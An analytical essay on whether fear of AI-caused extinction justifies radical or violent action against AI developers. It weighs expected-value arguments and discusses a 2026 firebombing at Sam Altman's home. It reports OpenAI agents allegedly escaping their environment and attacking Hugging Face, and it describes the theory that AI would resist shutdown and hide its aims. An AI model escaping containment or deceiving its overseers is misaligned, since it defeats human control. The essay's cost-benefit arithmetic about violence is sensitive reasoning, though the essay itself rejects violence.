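# Can Radical Action Against AI Developers Be Justified by Its Consequences?

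## What radical action means and how the argument for it runs

Radical action against AI developers is pressure that goes beyond ordinary lobbying, voting and argument. It ranges from hunger strikes and blockades to violence. Many of the people who take part believe that companies are on the way to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental work, and that it may kill everyone.

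Critics of this belief often argue that someone who expects extinction, and who also thinks that only results matter, should accept extreme measures against the companies, including violence. The moral premise here is consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its results are compared with those of the alternatives. The critics mostly intend the argument as an objection, a sign that the belief is dangerous to spread, but a frightened person could take it at face value. It should be stated in full because the short version leaves out the premises that are hardest to defend.

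### Four classes of measure

Lawful pressure includes open letters, resignations, marches and hunger strikes, and only its more drastic forms count as radical. A mild example is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement in which 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Nonviolent lawbreaking includes blocking an entrance or trespassing at the risk of arrest. Violence means attacks by private persons on property or people, and injuring someone is far more serious than breaking a window. State force ranges from legal compulsion to military strikes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that halting the race would require coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. The treaty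 it proposes counts as state force because it ultimately depends on what its members will do to a party that breaks it.

Each of these classes of action has to be judged separately, because they differ in most of the factors that decide the verdict. One such factor is who is harmed. A hunger striker bears most of the harm themselves. A blockade takes some hours from other people and may leave the protesters with criminal records. Violence harms people who never agreed to it, and the harm is irreversible if someone dies.

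The measures also work in different ways, if they work at all. A government can compel every company on its territory to stop, and keep compelling them. A private attacker, who lacks that power, can do damage once, and after that everything depends on how the company, the police, legislators and the public react. We can therefore infer very little about what an attack would achieve from evidence that a hunger strike won sympathy.

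Whether an act is justified also depends on who has the authority to do it. Most people think a court may lock up a tax evader but his neighbours may not, even if the confinement would be the same. A good case for an enforceable treaty doesn't entitle private individuals to use coercion themselves. Revulsion at an attack is also not a reason to condemn a sit-in.

### Why some researchers fear superintelligence

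Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Writers differ on which outcomes count. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne include extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, and the loss of humans' ability to make meaningful choices. They exclude the milder case in which AI systems govern but people keep a good deal of freedom in their private lives.

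The mathematician Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, bases the case for concern on a few claims. Machines vastly better than humans at the mental skills needed to take over the world are possible, since it would be bizarre if evolution's crude local search had produced the best possible brain. Such machines may come soon, particularly once AI can speed up its own improvement by doing AI research. And unless developers take great care, the machines' goals may differ from ours. Häggström relies on two theses associated with Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a machine will not be kind just because it is intelligent. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, almost any final goal gives a capable agent reason to preserve itself, gather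 resources and keep its goals from changing, which would set it against people who want to switch it off. It would also have reason to hide these aims until it was strong enough to win. Häggström admits that nobody has proved these claims mathematically, but thinks they have held up under more than a decade of criticism.

People inside the companies have similar worries. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep growing its systems responsibly at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had escaped their intended environment the month before and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that OpenAI paused part of its development work in response. *Top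 AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

There are many estimates of the danger, and they vary widely. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5%, but a minority of very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) uses these figures as a baseline for its own audience at Harvard, which was much more worried. Wording seems to have made only a modest difference to the survey's results. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's organisers say that they asked about such outcomes in four versions, and that the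 median was 10% for one version and 5% for the others.

Individual figures tend to be higher. In The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he calls "ridiculously high". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has given a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation, a category broader than extinction. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky puts the chance of annihilation above 95%.

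Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne offer one of the more transparent methods for arriving at such numbers. In their scheme, humanity survives if any one of four things happens: science fails to produce extremely powerful AI, humanity bans it, the systems have no goal of destroying us, or we can reliably detect and disable the ones that do. The probability of destruction is the chance that all four safeguards fail, found by multiplying each one's chance of failing given that the earlier ones have failed. If each safeguard has a 50% chance of working, the probability of destruction is 6.25%. At 10% each it is about 66%, and at 90% each it is one in ten thousand. The method makes clear where people disagree, but it cannot supply the probabilities for each safeguard.

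Shendruk (2026) makes roughly this complaint in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objecting that such percentages make claims with no data behind them seem scientific. She was responding to a post by Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. The spread in researchers' answers to the survey question supports her, since they ran from 0% to 100%, as Kauk (2026) notes in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. He then put the question to 241 language models and got a median of 10% with a much narrower range, but the models learned from human writing on the subject, so their answers are hardly independent evidence.

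Other dissenters object to the focus on extinction as well as the numbers. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, warn that attention to a distant extinction may keep society from dealing with the disruption AI causes today, and critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* name discrimination, privacy and labour rights among the neglected problems. Häggström answers that people who dismiss the risk rarely say which step of the reasoning is wrong. Both sides have a point, since there is no track record of superintelligences from which to estimate a frequency, but that lack is not evidence that the probability is zero.

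### The premises

With the danger in view, the argument for radical action runs like this:

1. The danger is grave: AI development on its present course carries a serious probability of existential catastrophe.
2. The developers cause it: the risk would be lower if they stopped.
3. The proposed measure would reduce it.
4. Nothing less costly would do as well.
5. Only results count.

If all five hold, the measure is right. For a consequentialist, it is also required, because an agent ought to do whatever has the best results. This is why critics say the belief commits people to extreme measures.

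The premise that the danger is grave gets most of the attention and is perhaps the easiest to grant. A reader can accept it without agreeing with Yudkowsky, because even a 5% chance of everyone dying is a far larger risk than any regulator would accept from an aircraft. Someone who thinks the whole scenario is an illusion will reject the premise and therefore the argument.

The premise that developers cause the danger is true in the sense that they build the systems, but the argument also needs it to mean that the risk would be lower if they built less. Whether it would be depends on replaceability, the degree to which others take over the work when one person or company stops.

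The next claim, that the measure would reduce the risk, needs the most support. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne list what a ban on dangerous AI research would take. Decision-makers must come to believe that AI is extremely dangerous, judge that the danger outweighs the benefits, and coordinate even though each gains by continuing. A protest or an attack could help bring about one of those conditions, or it could delay the work directly. Each route can also backfire. An act that leads the public to associate the warning with fanatics makes decision-makers harder to convince, and a company that feels besieged may share less with outsiders and trust its rivals less.

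The requirement that no less harmful measure would work as well is easy to overlook. A measure may do some good and still be wrong because a milder one would do the same good. The alternatives include lobbying, lawful protest and technical safety research, and the comparison must count the measure's effects on them. If legislators stop listening to a peaceful campaign because of a stranger's violence, that loss counts against the violence.

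The last premise is the moral one. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne use a close relative of it, the "common decency premise" that nobody should take a step they expect to leave matters worse than holding back would. They acknowledge in a note that some moral philosophers reject this as a general rule, for instance because a promise can bind us even when keeping it makes matters slightly worse. Consequentialism goes further than the common decency premise appears to, because it also rules out any prior limit on what one may do to others for a good enough result. Consequentialists themselves disagree about whether to judge each act by its own results (act consequentialism) or by the rules whose general acceptance has the best results (rule consequentialism).

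### Why the sign of the change decides

Nobody can know in advance what a measure will do, so consequentialists usually reason with expected value: the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up. For a measure aimed at existential risk the sum reduces, if one ignores minor side effects, to

$$\text{net value} = \Delta p \times V - H$$

where Δ*p* is the amount by which the measure changes the probability of catastrophe (counted as positive when the risk falls and negative when it rises), *V* is what is at stake, and *H* is the direct harm the measure does.

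Writers disagree about what *V* should include. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes two ways of counting. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves, so *V* is at most the roughly 8 billion lives now on Earth. On further-loss views, the absence of all later generations is an additional loss, possibly an enormous one. Writers sympathetic to such views have estimated that 10^58 or more people, most of them digital minds, could one day live in the universe. Torres holds an equivalence view and is sceptical of the extinction scenario itself.

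Even with the smaller figure of 8 billion lives, a measure that lowered the risk by one in a million would save an expected 8,000 lives, so this arithmetic would easily justify the measure if it killed one person. With 10^58 lives at stake, no harm that a private person could do would noticeably change the result. Critics are right to be alarmed that a large enough *V* makes *H* irrelevant.

But *V* multiplies increases in risk as well as reductions. If the measure raises the risk by one in a million, the expected loss is 8,000 lives, plus the direct harm. Higher stakes therefore increase the expected harm from backfire, an effect that works against the measure's aim, in the same proportion as the expected benefit.

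It helps to put the uncertainty in explicitly. Let *q* be the probability that the measure helps, lowering the risk by *a*, and suppose that otherwise it backfires and raises the risk by *b*. The expected change is then

$$\Delta p = qa - (1-q)b$$

and, with direct harm too small to matter, the measure comes out ahead only if *q* is greater than *b*/(*a* + *b*). The stakes have dropped out. Someone who counts 10^58 future people needs exactly as much confidence that the measure will help as someone who counts only the living. Where a backfire would do three times as much damage as a success would do good, that confidence has to exceed 75%, however much is at stake. An even chance of lowering the risk by two in a million, set against an even chance of raising it by three in a million, comes to an expected loss of 4,000 present lives, although a success was as likely as a failure.

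How much a radical act would change the probability of doom depends little on how high that probability already is. Someone who puts it at 95% and someone who puts it at 5% can agree completely about what a given blockade would change. A risk of 95% can fall a long way but rise by only five points, and this asymmetry would matter for a measure that could shift the risk by many points, such as an effective global ban. It hardly matters for the acts of individuals, which are likely to have tiny effects in either direction.

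Large stakes also affect the comparison with less harmful alternatives, because the difference between two measures in Δ*p* far outweighs the difference in *H*. A peaceful campaign is therefore preferable mainly if it reduces the risk more, and its being peaceful counts for little in itself. So for a strict consequentialist, the case against violence rests very heavily on evidence about effects. No one can observe Δ*p* directly, so the available evidence concerns proxies: whether work stopped or moved elsewhere, whether a legislature acted, and whether public support rose or fell.

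### Accidents and unemployment as routes to a ban

Two published arguments have this structure, though neither is a call for violence. Both are for accepting some harm now to lower the risk of extinction, and both start from the premise that people will ban dangerous AI only after it has hurt them.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne apply this idea to safety research. In what they call the Crucial Scenario, an AI system built in 2030 could destroy a small city, but a safety technology stops it. Because the city survives, nobody intervenes to halt further development. In 2040 a more powerful system gets past the old technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, the survivors might have banned the research in time. They conclude that much safety work has a hidden downside, because each accident it prevents would have served as a warning.

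With stakes this high, the formula leaves little room for ordinary moral scruples. Counting only present lives, a disaster that killed a city of 100,000 people would be expected to save more lives than it took if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than one part in 80,000. Cappelen and his co-authors do not conclude that such a disaster would be justified. They say that the hidden downside of preventing accidents is difficult to estimate, that preventing any particular accident may make almost no difference to the chance of a ban, and that prevention spares people the harm the accident would have done. They recommend "accident leveraging", which means working to ensure that any accident or near miss that does happen leads to a ban.

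Their historical evidence is mixed. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chornobyl and Fukushima made nuclear reactors harder to build. Yet by their own figures, air pollution kills roughly 7 million people a year and cars kill more than a million, and neither has led to a ban. The kind of accident also matters. If it looks like human error or a flaw that engineers can fix, people push for a fix rather than a ban.

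Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne give the idea a more abstract form with the story of a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only delay her fall until she is higher, so it would be wrong to give it to her. Similarly, if some serious AI failure is bound to come, if failures get worse as systems grow more powerful, and if safety measures delay the first failure, then safety measures make things worse in expectation. They present this as a puzzle in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a highly implausible conclusion, and they invite readers to find the faulty premise. The most likely candidate is the premise that failure is certain, because a climber who might reach the top should be given the chalk.

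In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred respond to the accident argument by proposing a different route to a ban on advanced AI research. They doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a distant and uncertain good. They also doubt that useful accidents will happen, since a dangerous system might behave well until it was too strong to stop. Unemployment seems to them a better way to bring about a ban. If AI displaces workers quickly, the anger could lead labour movements in many countries to support one, and mass job loss is harder than an accident to dismiss as a technical glitch. The displacement has to be fast, because slow displacement lets governments buy off discontented workers and leaves each worker to see the loss as a personal failure. So, at least in the short run, people worried about extinction might have to support faster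 automation and oppose policies that soften its effects.

Sterri and Skjelbred call their strategy "ethically dubious". They argue that, because business ethics already allows firms to replace workers with machines, the strategy is less bad than exploiting accidents, which they place closer to terrorism. They also acknowledge that it could backfire. Sudden unemployment among educated people could increase the number of people willing and able to misuse AI, raise the danger of nuclear war, or bring authoritarian governments to power and so destroy the international cooperation that a ban needs. The strategy also has a practical problem, since some members of the movement would have to speed up automation while others rallied its victims, and the plan might collapse once the public learned of it.

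In their published response, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne first insist that nothing in their proposal supports causing accidents, or even allowing them in the morally relevant sense. The distinction is fair, but their original paper makes it somewhat hard to maintain. It suggests that people who take accident leveraging seriously may have reason to prefer making companies pay for damage afterwards to licensing products before release, partly because licensing prevents more accidents.

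On unemployment, Cappelen and his co-authors know of no good example in which fear of labour unrest led to a permanent ban on automation in a whole field. The Luddites, who fought textile machinery in nineteenth-century England, failed, and the nearest thing to a success is New Jersey's rule against drivers pumping their own petrol. Unrest in one country also has little effect on policy in another, and a country that declined to join a ban could expect to grow faster than those that did. Rapid automation might also make a ban harder to achieve, because an economy that has come to depend on AI cannot easily give it up. They say they are unsure how to weigh that effect against the stronger public support for a ban that unrest might bring. The sign of Δ*p* therefore remains open even for a nonviolent measure such as mass layoffs, and they see a need to find some way to test or model it.

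## The April 2026 attack on the OpenAI chief executive's home and what followed

Before dawn on 10 April 2026 someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (2026), in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, alleges that a 20-year-old man had come from Texas to kill Altman. The man then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break in and said he had come to burn the building and kill anyone inside. Federal prosecutors charged him with attempted destruction of property by means of explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm. California brought eight more charges, including two of attempted murder, and he pleaded not guilty to those on 5 May. On 8 July a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether the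 state has enough evidence for a trial, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

A trial may change what is known about what he did and why. It is easier to examine the consequences that outsiders can see, such as whether companies slowed down and how they came to treat peaceful campaigners. But it is hard to tell from a single event whether the attack caused any such changes, because opposition to AI was already growing before April and much else happened in the following months that could explain them.

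### Work at the companies

OpenAI continued its business after the attack. A few days later, Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* called the violence "completely ineffectual" and predicted that it would not stop the spread of AI systems. That prediction has held up. The same issue reported that OpenAI had opened its first permanent London office and that its head of revenue had sent staff a combative memo about competition with Anthropic. Six weeks after the attack, Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* (2026) described investors as still "raining money" on AI companies.

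By July OpenAI was testing experimental models capable of breaking into another company's systems. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) running on those models attacked the Hugging Face platform for about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while training and experimenting with its models. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, but no one disputes that the agents got out. Three months after the firebombing, the company was still building more capable systems.

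OpenAI partially paused after the Hugging Face incident, which is a small piece of evidence that accidents make developers hold back. The firebombing led to no comparable pause.

The attack may have caused small delays, for example if a recruit turned down a job or managers lost a week to security meetings. Outsiders would find such delays almost impossible to detect, and competitors could make up for them. Platformer reported that in April the two leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had revenue running at $30 billion and $25 billion a year respectively. OpenAI's head of revenue told staff that Anthropic's accounting inflated its figure by $8 billion, which would still leave it at $22 billion. If OpenAI had shut down completely, its customers and investors could have turned to a rival of roughly the same size, and many of its researchers could have found work there.

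Axios argues that hostility to AI could slow its adoption, and that investors underrate the danger. It cites SpaceX's prospectus, in which the company tells prospective shareholders that governments may restrict AI if people come to see it as very disruptive. But the hostility Axios describes is booed executives, workers threatening to strike and protests against data centres, so if it does slow the industry, we will learn very little about the effects of firebombing.

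### Danger and punishment

The attack injured nobody. The top of a driveway gate caught fire, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*, and a state prosecutor told the bail hearing that it was "frankly luck" that no one was hurt. Prosecutors and the defense disagree about how close the attack came to killing someone. In April, officials would not say whether Altman was at home, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported in May that prosecutors said he and a security guard had been present and in danger. A public defender called the attack "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026).

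The attack could have killed people, and a consequentialist has to count that risk as well as the harm actually done. A fire at an occupied house can kill people who have nothing to do with AI. The staff at OpenAI's headquarters also faced a man who had allegedly told security guards that he meant to kill people there. Hardly any of the people at risk could have changed OpenAI's plans.

The accused man could spend most of his life in prison. The federal explosives charge carries five to 20 years, and the firearm charge up to ten more. The state charges carry 19 years to life, according to Newsday. A judge refused to release him before trial. The federal prosecutor in charge said his office would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an intent to change public policy or coerce officials. Someone who used violence to bring about a ban on AI would have that intent.

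His mental state is also in dispute. His lawyers say he was suffering from acute psychosis and had started seeing a psychiatrist in February. Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home* reports that San Francisco's district attorney said there was no evidence of mental illness and described him as understanding what he believed his mission to be. The judge at the bail hearing acknowledged that he might be seriously ill but held him for the public's safety. ABC7 San Francisco reports that by July the court had heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, although his lawyers were not then requesting it. If his lawyers are right about his illness, the case is poor evidence of what fear of extinction leads mentally healthy people to do.

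The attack also affected people other than the accused man. His mother moved to be near him during the case. In June the police were trying to identify a young woman they thought might have helped him, according to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026).

### Threats and guards

Five days after the firebombing, a man got into the lobby of Anthropic's offices and told a guard that one of the company's executives was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The encounter ended without violence or an arrest, according to records of the incident reported in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026). That month, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened employees' children. San Francisco police responded to several threats against staff at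 Anthropic and OpenAI.

These threats reached people whose work an attacker worried about extinction should want to protect. Anthropic employs safety researchers, including Evan Hubinger, who has warned of extinction. A threat against the company's employees covers those who try to make the models safe as well as those who make them more powerful.

Lin (2026), in *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year*, reports that threats against AI executives rose sevenfold in 2026. The whole rise should not be attributed to the firebombing, because the violence had other sources. A few days earlier, someone had fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who supported a data centre. The figure is also hard to interpret, since a sevenfold increase can start from a low number, and after a well-publicised attack people report messages that they would once have deleted.

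Two days after the firebombing, two people in their twenties allegedly fired at Altman's house from a car. Fortune (2026) called the two incidents the most visible attacks yet on the head of an AI company, but added that it was unclear whether the pair had targeted him. According to Platformer, OpenAI said the shooting was unrelated, so the apparent pattern may be misleading.

Il Post's *Le minacce contro le aziende di AI sono in aumento* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI, Anthropic and others were spending millions of dollars on their executives' security. In Dawn's *Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures*, a provider of executive protection describes a clear rise in demand in recent months. But Anthropic spent its $2.75 million on guarding its chief executive in 2025, before the attack, so the figure is a baseline and shows that the company already took the danger seriously.

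This spending is also too small to hold back AI development. $2.75 million is less than 0.01 per cent of the $30 billion a year that Anthropic was taking in by the following spring, and seven times as much would still be under 0.1 per cent. The greater harm may be to openness. Ellis and colleagues found executives reconsidering their security and how they talk about their products to a wary public. Nobody has yet shown that the people who run the companies have become less frank about the dangers, but if they do, voters and legislators will lose one of their reasons for taking those dangers seriously.

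### The monitoring of activists at Anthropic

On 10 September 2026 two outlets reported that Anthropic was paying attention to people who protest against it. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*, described a system for tracking anti-AI activism. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic To Track Anti-AI Activists Before Crime Using 'Predictive' Surveillance* (2026) described a security strategy that includes activism among potential threats. According to the article, the company wants to deal with threats early and keep the public's trust.

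A company whose employees have received death threats has good reason to want warning of the next one, but monitoring "activism" would cover a great many harmless people. Suppose one activist in 10,000 would ever turn violent, and a monitoring system always caught that person but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. It would flag about 100 peaceful people for each dangerous one. These numbers are hypothetical, but the problem arises whenever violence is rare in the monitored group. Violence is rare among activists opposed to AI. The Verge noted after the April attack that the vast majority of demonstrations against AI had been nonviolent.

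It is unclear how much the firebombing had to do with the system. The order of events and the series of threats that spring are consistent with a connection. But Anthropic was already spending heavily on security in 2025, and in 2026 it was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives any company a reason to review its risks. The attack may have led the company to do sooner what it would have done anyway.

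Even so, the reports matter for the requirement that no less harmful measure would work as well. If campaigners who have broken no law believe that a company is watching them, some may stay away from protests and others may stop talking to its employees. The attack would then have weakened lawful pressure on the companies as well as failing to slow them. It is not known whether campaigners have changed their behaviour.

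### Anti-technology extremism as a field of study

Terrorism researchers have begun to study opposition to AI as a possible source of political violence. *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), published by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, argues that anti-technology content on social media can draw people towards violence. It distinguishes movements that aim only to destroy a technology or industrial society from movements with other aims that use complaints about technology to recruit.

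Most of the history in this research concerns people who oppose technology in general. GNET traces the modern form of this opposition to Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who thought the industrial system was beyond human control and that people were unsuited to life in it. The scholar Mauro Lubrano has identified similar ideas in parts of the anarchist, ecological and fascist fringes. People who fear superintelligence usually object to much less. Many of them build AI for a living, and someone who wants a few companies to halt their most dangerous work may be happy with the rest of modern technology. GNET allows for this difference by placing attacks motivated by AI at one end of a scale and the wish to destroy all industry at the other. It also grants that many of the grievances are legitimate.

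GNET also cites a study that found a robust association between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. This association does not establish that the fear causes the support, since people who distrust institutions might be more inclined to both. Fear of technology is also broader than fear of extinction, since it could include worry about jobs or surveillance. And far more people express support for violence in surveys than commit it.

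How researchers describe attackers also affects how the authorities respond to them. In Dawn's report, Lubrano objects to calling them lone wolves because they are embedded in "some sort of digital ecosystem", even though the recent attacks had no demonstrable ties to one another. He may be right that few people arrive at such ideas alone, but if the "ecosystem" is part of the problem, anyone who publishes warnings about AI could be treated as part of it. Some counterterrorism writers already count disillusioned AI researchers as a possible insider threat, which would make it awkward for a conscientious employee to speak out. The same writers warn that treating opposition to AI as a security matter could make violence more likely, because people who see no legitimate outlet for a grievance are more likely to turn to force.

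The field existed before the April attack, which now serves as a standard example. Lubrano's work covers insurrectionary anarchists and eco-extremists as well as AI, and Dawn reports that he connects the recent incidents to the vandalism of Tesla cars and dealerships in 2025.

### The movement's response and the 2025 alarm

Groups that campaign against rapid AI development explicitly denounced violence after the attacks on Altman's home, The Verge reported. A sceptic can fairly say that condemning violence is easy, and that any group in their position would have done it, if only to protect itself. Campaigners' actions when they think one of their own may be dangerous are better evidence of their views, and such a case had arisen a few months earlier.

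Stop AI, founded in 2024 and based in Oakland, California, wants a ban on artificial general intelligence, AI that matches humans in all areas. Police have arrested some of its members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices, so it is well towards the radical end of the movement. In late 2025 one of its founders punched another leader of the group in a dispute, according to that leader. The group expelled him, and days later he disappeared. Stop AI feared that he might attack OpenAI and contacted the company and the police, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. No attack came, and as of July 2026 he was still missing.

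Although the episode doesn't prove what he intended, it does show that people willing to face arrest for blockading a company were also willing to help protect it. They acted on the distinction between nonviolent lawbreaking and violence. The episode also suggests that peaceful activists can provide warnings, since they are likely to notice before a security department does when an acquaintance becomes frightening. A company that treats all of them as suspects risks losing that help.

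### The argument over blame

Within days people were connecting the attack to warnings about extinction. Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026), citing court documents, reported that the accused man had allegedly written about these warnings himself. In its headline for their Associated Press story, Fortune called him an "AI doomer", a mocking term for people who expect AI to end in disaster. At the end of April the Australian site news.com.au published *‘Existential risk’: AI Panic Getting Out of Hand* (2026), which presented recent violence against supporters of AI as a reflection of existential dread. Critics have gone further and made a separate claim, that violence follows logically from a belief in extinction.

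In a blog post after the attack, Altman suggested that a critical profile of him in The New Yorker may have contributed to it, according to SFist (2026). He also called the public's fear and anxiety about AI justified, and asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

Platformer's columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, replied that the heads of the AI companies had used this rhetoric for a decade. In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2023 he, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. If warnings about extinction are to blame for the attack, the companies' leaders share the responsibility. The columnist added that none of this meant Altman deserved to be attacked.

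There are other possible explanations for the attack. Experts cited in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) point to talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive, which they say can make people desperate. Platformer suggests that people are less likely to turn to violence if they believe votes and laws can control AI companies, and it accuses OpenAI of undermining that belief by lobbying against regulation in California and the European Union. The defence attributes the attack to psychosis.

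One case cannot show which of these explanations is right, and they could all be true. A person in a mental health crisis may take his fears from whatever alarming subject is in the news. To show that extinction warnings raise the risk of violence, a researcher would need to compare people who had encountered them with similar people who had not, and violence is so rare that the comparison would have to include an enormous number of people. Nearly all of the warnings' very large audience has attacked nobody, so one attacker's reading is weak evidence of how the warnings affect the rest. The warnings could still be harmful, because even a tiny increase in each person's risk of violence could produce an attack in a big enough audience.

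The firebombing gave opponents of warnings about AI a new argument. Even if the argument is weak, people who warn about the danger now have to spend time distancing themselves from the attack. It is unknown how much this has reduced their influence.

### Public opinion and the law

The public was already turning against AI when the attack took place. Platformer cited a survey in which AI was rising in importance to voters faster than any other issue, and most voters thought that AI was advancing too quickly and that superintelligence would mostly harm people. A Fortune (2026) article published six days after the attack attributed the hostility to lost entry-level jobs, strain on local power grids and rising electricity bills. It reported that local resistance had blocked or delayed 20 data centre projects, worth a combined $98 billion, in the spring of 2025 alone.

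By September, Krištopaitytė reported, 52% of Americans were worried about AI. That figure can't be compared directly with the earlier ones, because worrying about AI is different from thinking that it advances too quickly. Together the surveys indicate that concern remained widespread, but we can't tell from them whether the firebombing increased it, reduced it or had no effect. A useful test would ask similar groups the same question just before and just after 10 April, and rule out other news as the cause of any change. Ruling out other news would be hard, because in the week before the attack Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model able to find unknown security flaws in old software, which gave people a new reason to worry about AI.

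The attack could also have affected people in opposite ways. Some may have felt more sympathy for Altman and his family and less for his critics, while others may have first heard about the risk of extinction because of the attack. These effects could have offset each other, leaving the average unchanged.

The attack's effect on legislation is also hard to judge. When it happened on 10 April, Maine was already close to temporarily banning the construction of data centres, and OpenAI was already supporting an Illinois bill that would have protected it from some claims for serious harm, according to Platformer. The attack therefore cannot have started either effort. California later sued OpenAI, asking a court to restrain the company and impose financial penalties. Campaigners want this kind of pressure, but the lawsuit's stated basis is the attack on Hugging Face.

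Officials responded most directly to the firebombing by prosecuting the accused man. When prosecutors announced the charges, the FBI's acting head in San Francisco promised to act against anyone who threatened "our nation's innovation leaders" or the firms he credited with economic growth. He spoke like a government official protecting an industry, though officials would probably condemn an attack on any large employer in similar terms, and his statement is weak evidence of how they would vote on or enforce limits on AI.

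## The dispute over whether fear of extinction implies violence

People who blame the firebombing on warnings about extinction often confuse the psychological claim that the warnings push a few unstable people into violence with the logical claim that anyone who believes the warnings ought to favour violence. The truth of the logical claim doesn't depend on whether any believer has hurt anyone, so an attack by a believer does nothing to prove it.

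### The charge

Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology*, published within days of the attack, makes the logical claim at length. It asks what moral framework allows people who expect extinction to stop at op-eds and conference speeches. Many of them, it argues, are utilitarians, who hold the best-known form of consequentialism and believe a larger harm justifies a more extreme response. On this view, even a modest probability of extinction would justify a great deal, and the movement has "no logical ceiling on justified action". Dossier accepts that the movement's leaders condemned the attack and seemed sincere, but objects that they have not said what should happen if petitions, elections and laws all fail.

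The argument that a larger harm justifies a more extreme response omits a necessary premise, that the response would reduce the danger. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) inadvertently shows why this premise matters. It blames "AI doomers" as a group for attacking offices and executives, and in the same sentence calls the attempt to stop AI "surely futile". Someone who judges actions only by their results would have no reason to make a futile attempt.

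On social media the charge is mostly a taunt. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected examples of people telling campaigners to act on their convictions or admit that they had none. He describes this as a trap: if campaigners support violence, they are dangerous and must be stopped, and if they reject it, they cannot mean what they say and can be ignored.

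*If you really believed X, you would do violence about it* examines the taunt in its title. Some people conclude from campaigners' nonviolence that AI poses no danger of extinction, which doesn't follow, because how campaigners behave has no bearing on what a superintelligence would do. Others conclude that the campaigners are insincere. This argument is better, because behaviour is evidence of belief, but it works only if a sincere believer would choose violence. A reply to the post lists what believers would also have to think before choosing it: that the violence would change whether or when the catastrophe comes, that the people they could attack control the outcome, and that no backlash would make things worse.

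*Taking political violence seriously* reports a more careful version of the charge, made by a friend of its author. He thought that if superintelligence was coming and would be terrible for humanity, people should do everything they could to stop it. He believed violence stops things by making the public pay attention and by frightening the people who do the work. Because he could not face that conclusion, he decided that superintelligence must be impossible. His version at least explains how violence would work, and both parts of the explanation are claims about cause and effect that could be false.

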